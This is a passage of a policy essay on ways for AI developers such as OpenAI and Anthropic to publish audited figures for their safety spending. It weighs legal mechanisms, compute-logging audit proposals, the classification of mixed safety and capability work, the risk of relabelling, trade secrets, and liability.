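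Attorneys general could go further than any of these, because they can demand a safety spending figure for the company, define what it covers and require an accountant to verify it. California and Delaware already require a yearly public report from OpenAI, but they don't specify any figures it must include. Adding such a requirement now would presumably take OpenAI's agreement. The states had the most leverage before they approved the restructuring, and they may have some again when OpenAI gives notice of a change in control or mission. This approach would not cover any developer that never had a charity to restructure, including Anthropic.

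| Place for the figure | Defined category | Entity and period | Public | Outside check | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety program in the Foundation's return | If the Foundation defines it | Foundation only, one year | Yes | Partial, through grant recipients | Foundation's board |
| Board's measure in a benefit statement | If the board defines it | Company, up to two years | Optional | None | Company's board |
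| Charter or bylaw clause | Only if the standard covers spending | Company, one year | Yes | If it requires certification of the figure | Stockholders, with the board for a charter change |
| Attorney general's terms | If the terms define it | Company, one year | If the terms require it | If the terms require it | State and OpenAI |

No row passes all four tests by default. A board measure combined with a bylaw could pass if the bylaw required yearly publication and an accountant's report on the figure itself. Accounting firms already give opinions on nonfinancial figures, such as greenhouse gas emissions, so they could in principle examine the share of computing used for safety.

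### What the law prevents

The law doesn't allow the Foundation to include the company's spending, or the cost of staff the company lends for free, in the expense columns of its own return.

Any further disclosure is voluntary. A listed company may break down its research and development expense in more detail than accounting rules require. Listed companies also often publish unaudited operating metrics, such as monthly users, and the SEC expects them to define these metrics and disclose changes in how they calculate them. Anthropic could repeat its safety share in every annual report as an unaudited metric, with the same disclosures.

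Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that developers should regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors should check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a procedure in which the developer logs every computing job with its owner, chip type, code and data, sorts the jobs into categories, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would include a description of the method and an estimated error rate. Consecutive two-week reports would cover the whole year, avoiding the problem with Anthropic's single week.

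These proposals are meant to slow AI development, and any information they produce about safety spending is almost a by-product. They also cover only computing, so a developer could comply fully without publishing anything about what it pays its safety researchers.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

The usual objection to any safety figure is that nobody can separate safety work from capability work. Anthropic responded by leaving mixed work out. Dean and Larsen do the same, counting a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this kind of lopsided rule in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. They would much rather label a harmless project as capability work than miss real capability work, and they don't mind errors about projects that use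 little computing. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure, but they want a rule that reasonable experts would apply in mostly the same way, even if they disagree about how useful a project is.

The rule works better for limiting capability research than for producing a safety figure. Westover and Sheffield also exempt narrow product development, so work that isn't classed as capability research isn't necessarily safety work. The rule also ignores projects that need little computing, which makes sense when the aim is to slow training. But a careful study of whether a model lies to its users may need few chips and several highly paid staff, so a safety figure based on the rule could leave it out.

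A developer could avoid the argument over how to classify mixed work by publishing three amounts: spending on safety only, on capability only, and on both. In the invented example, those would be $0.6 billion, $8.0 billion and $1.4 billion. Readers who disagreed about whether to count the mixed amount as safety spending would still be using the same figures. Dividing mixed work by percentage, as the IRS tells charities to do with an employee's time, would give a single safety total but hide the judgement used to divide it.

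### Relabelling

Once people judge a developer by the share of its spending that goes to safety, its managers have a reason to relabel other work as safety. They could, for example, rename "post-training quality" as "behavioural safety". Charities have misreported fundraising costs under similar pressure.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the computing they use. If a developer had mislabelled a tenth of the computing it classed as non-capability, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled project among the 30 would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If it had mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance would be about 45 percent. These odds assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, but a manager who mislabels a project will probably also write a description that fits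 the label.

A developer could also raise its reported safety share by hiding capability work, which shrinks the reported total. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check both that the computing they can see follows the claimed split and that none is hidden from them. Outsiders can help a little with the second check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the computing that each of five large developers uses, including rented capacity. A developer that reported a total far below Epoch AI's estimate would need to explain the gap, though the estimate can't show what the chips were used for.

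Dean and Larsen think their basic audit method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. That is precise enough for their purpose. In their examples, capability research takes 66 percent of computing without pacing and 20 percent with it, a drop that would be clear even with an error of 6 points.

Sorting every job in the company may be hopeless as a way to get a safety figure, because the 6 percent error may be too large. In the paper's example without pacing, research that doesn't advance capability takes only 4 percent of all computing. If the error is also a share of all computing, it is larger than the amount being measured. An auditor who wanted a good safety figure would probably do better to start from the list of safety projects and check each one.

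### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers do have secrets to protect. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

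A safety figure could work the same way. An auditor would see the job logs in confidence and publish the total, the definition and an opinion. One yearly percentage would tell a rival very little. Anthropic evidently thought so in September, and developers have since published numbers that look more sensitive. OpenAI released a chart of how well its base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

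Frequent reports are harder to defend on this ground. In the invented example, the safety share falls from 8 to 3 percent whenever the developer trains a large model, so a rival could use reports issued every two weeks to work out when a training run began. A yearly figure hides the timing and still covers every week. Yearly reports seem better when the purpose is to track safety spending rather than to enforce a slowdown.

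Lawyers will worry more that investors will sue if the number is wrong. Dean and Larsen want developers to face that threat because lawsuits punish misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move the report to financial disclosures or another channel "with real liability". They expect chief executives and boards would check the numbers closely before signing.

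A developer can reduce the risk by publishing its definition of safety spending, its method and a range. For example, "between 5 and 7 percent, excluding mixed work" is much harder to dispute than "6 percent".

Directors who approved a low safety figure would face little legal risk under PBC law and would mostly risk embarrassment. A stockholder might cite a low share of spending on safety as evidence that the board had neglected the public benefit. But under the Delaware Code, if directors have no conflict of interest, failing to balance the competing interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise.

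### Spending as a measure of safety

The most serious objection is that even a perfectly accurate spending figure wouldn't show whether the models are safe. A team that found a cheaper way to run its experiments would report less spending and might have achieved more. Anthropic cautioned that the share of computing doesn't represent its overall effort on safety, IT之家 reported.

The share of spending that goes to safety can't be used to rank developers by how dangerous their models are. But developers make claims about their effort as well as their results, and spending is a fair test of the claims about effort. If a company told the public that safety was its first priority while that share fell from 6 percent to 2 percent over three years, people would be entitled to ask why.

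A developer might have a good reason for letting safety research's share of its computing fall over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model's standard case, when the extra safety computing comes from customers, the best plan schedules it early relative to customer use. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, this plan cuts the chance to 51 percent. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, so they can't show whether real spending works.

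The source of the computing also affects the reported share. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research computing, uses 6 for safety, and then adds 6 more to safety. If the added units come from capability research, the safety share rises to 12 percent. If they come from computing that serves customers, total research computing grows to 106 units and the share is 11.3 percent. The safety team gets 12 units either way, which is a reason to publish the amount along with the percentage.

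Developers could report the share they spend on safety before anyone knows which safety research will matter, though they might object that it is too early to commit to a measure. Reporting a share is a much weaker commitment than fixing one, and a developer that learned something new could change its spending and explain the change in the next report. Gan tested rules that give safety a constant share and found that committing to one before the safety technology is known loses little, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception may well apply to Anthropic, which has said that some of its safety research has "for-profit value".
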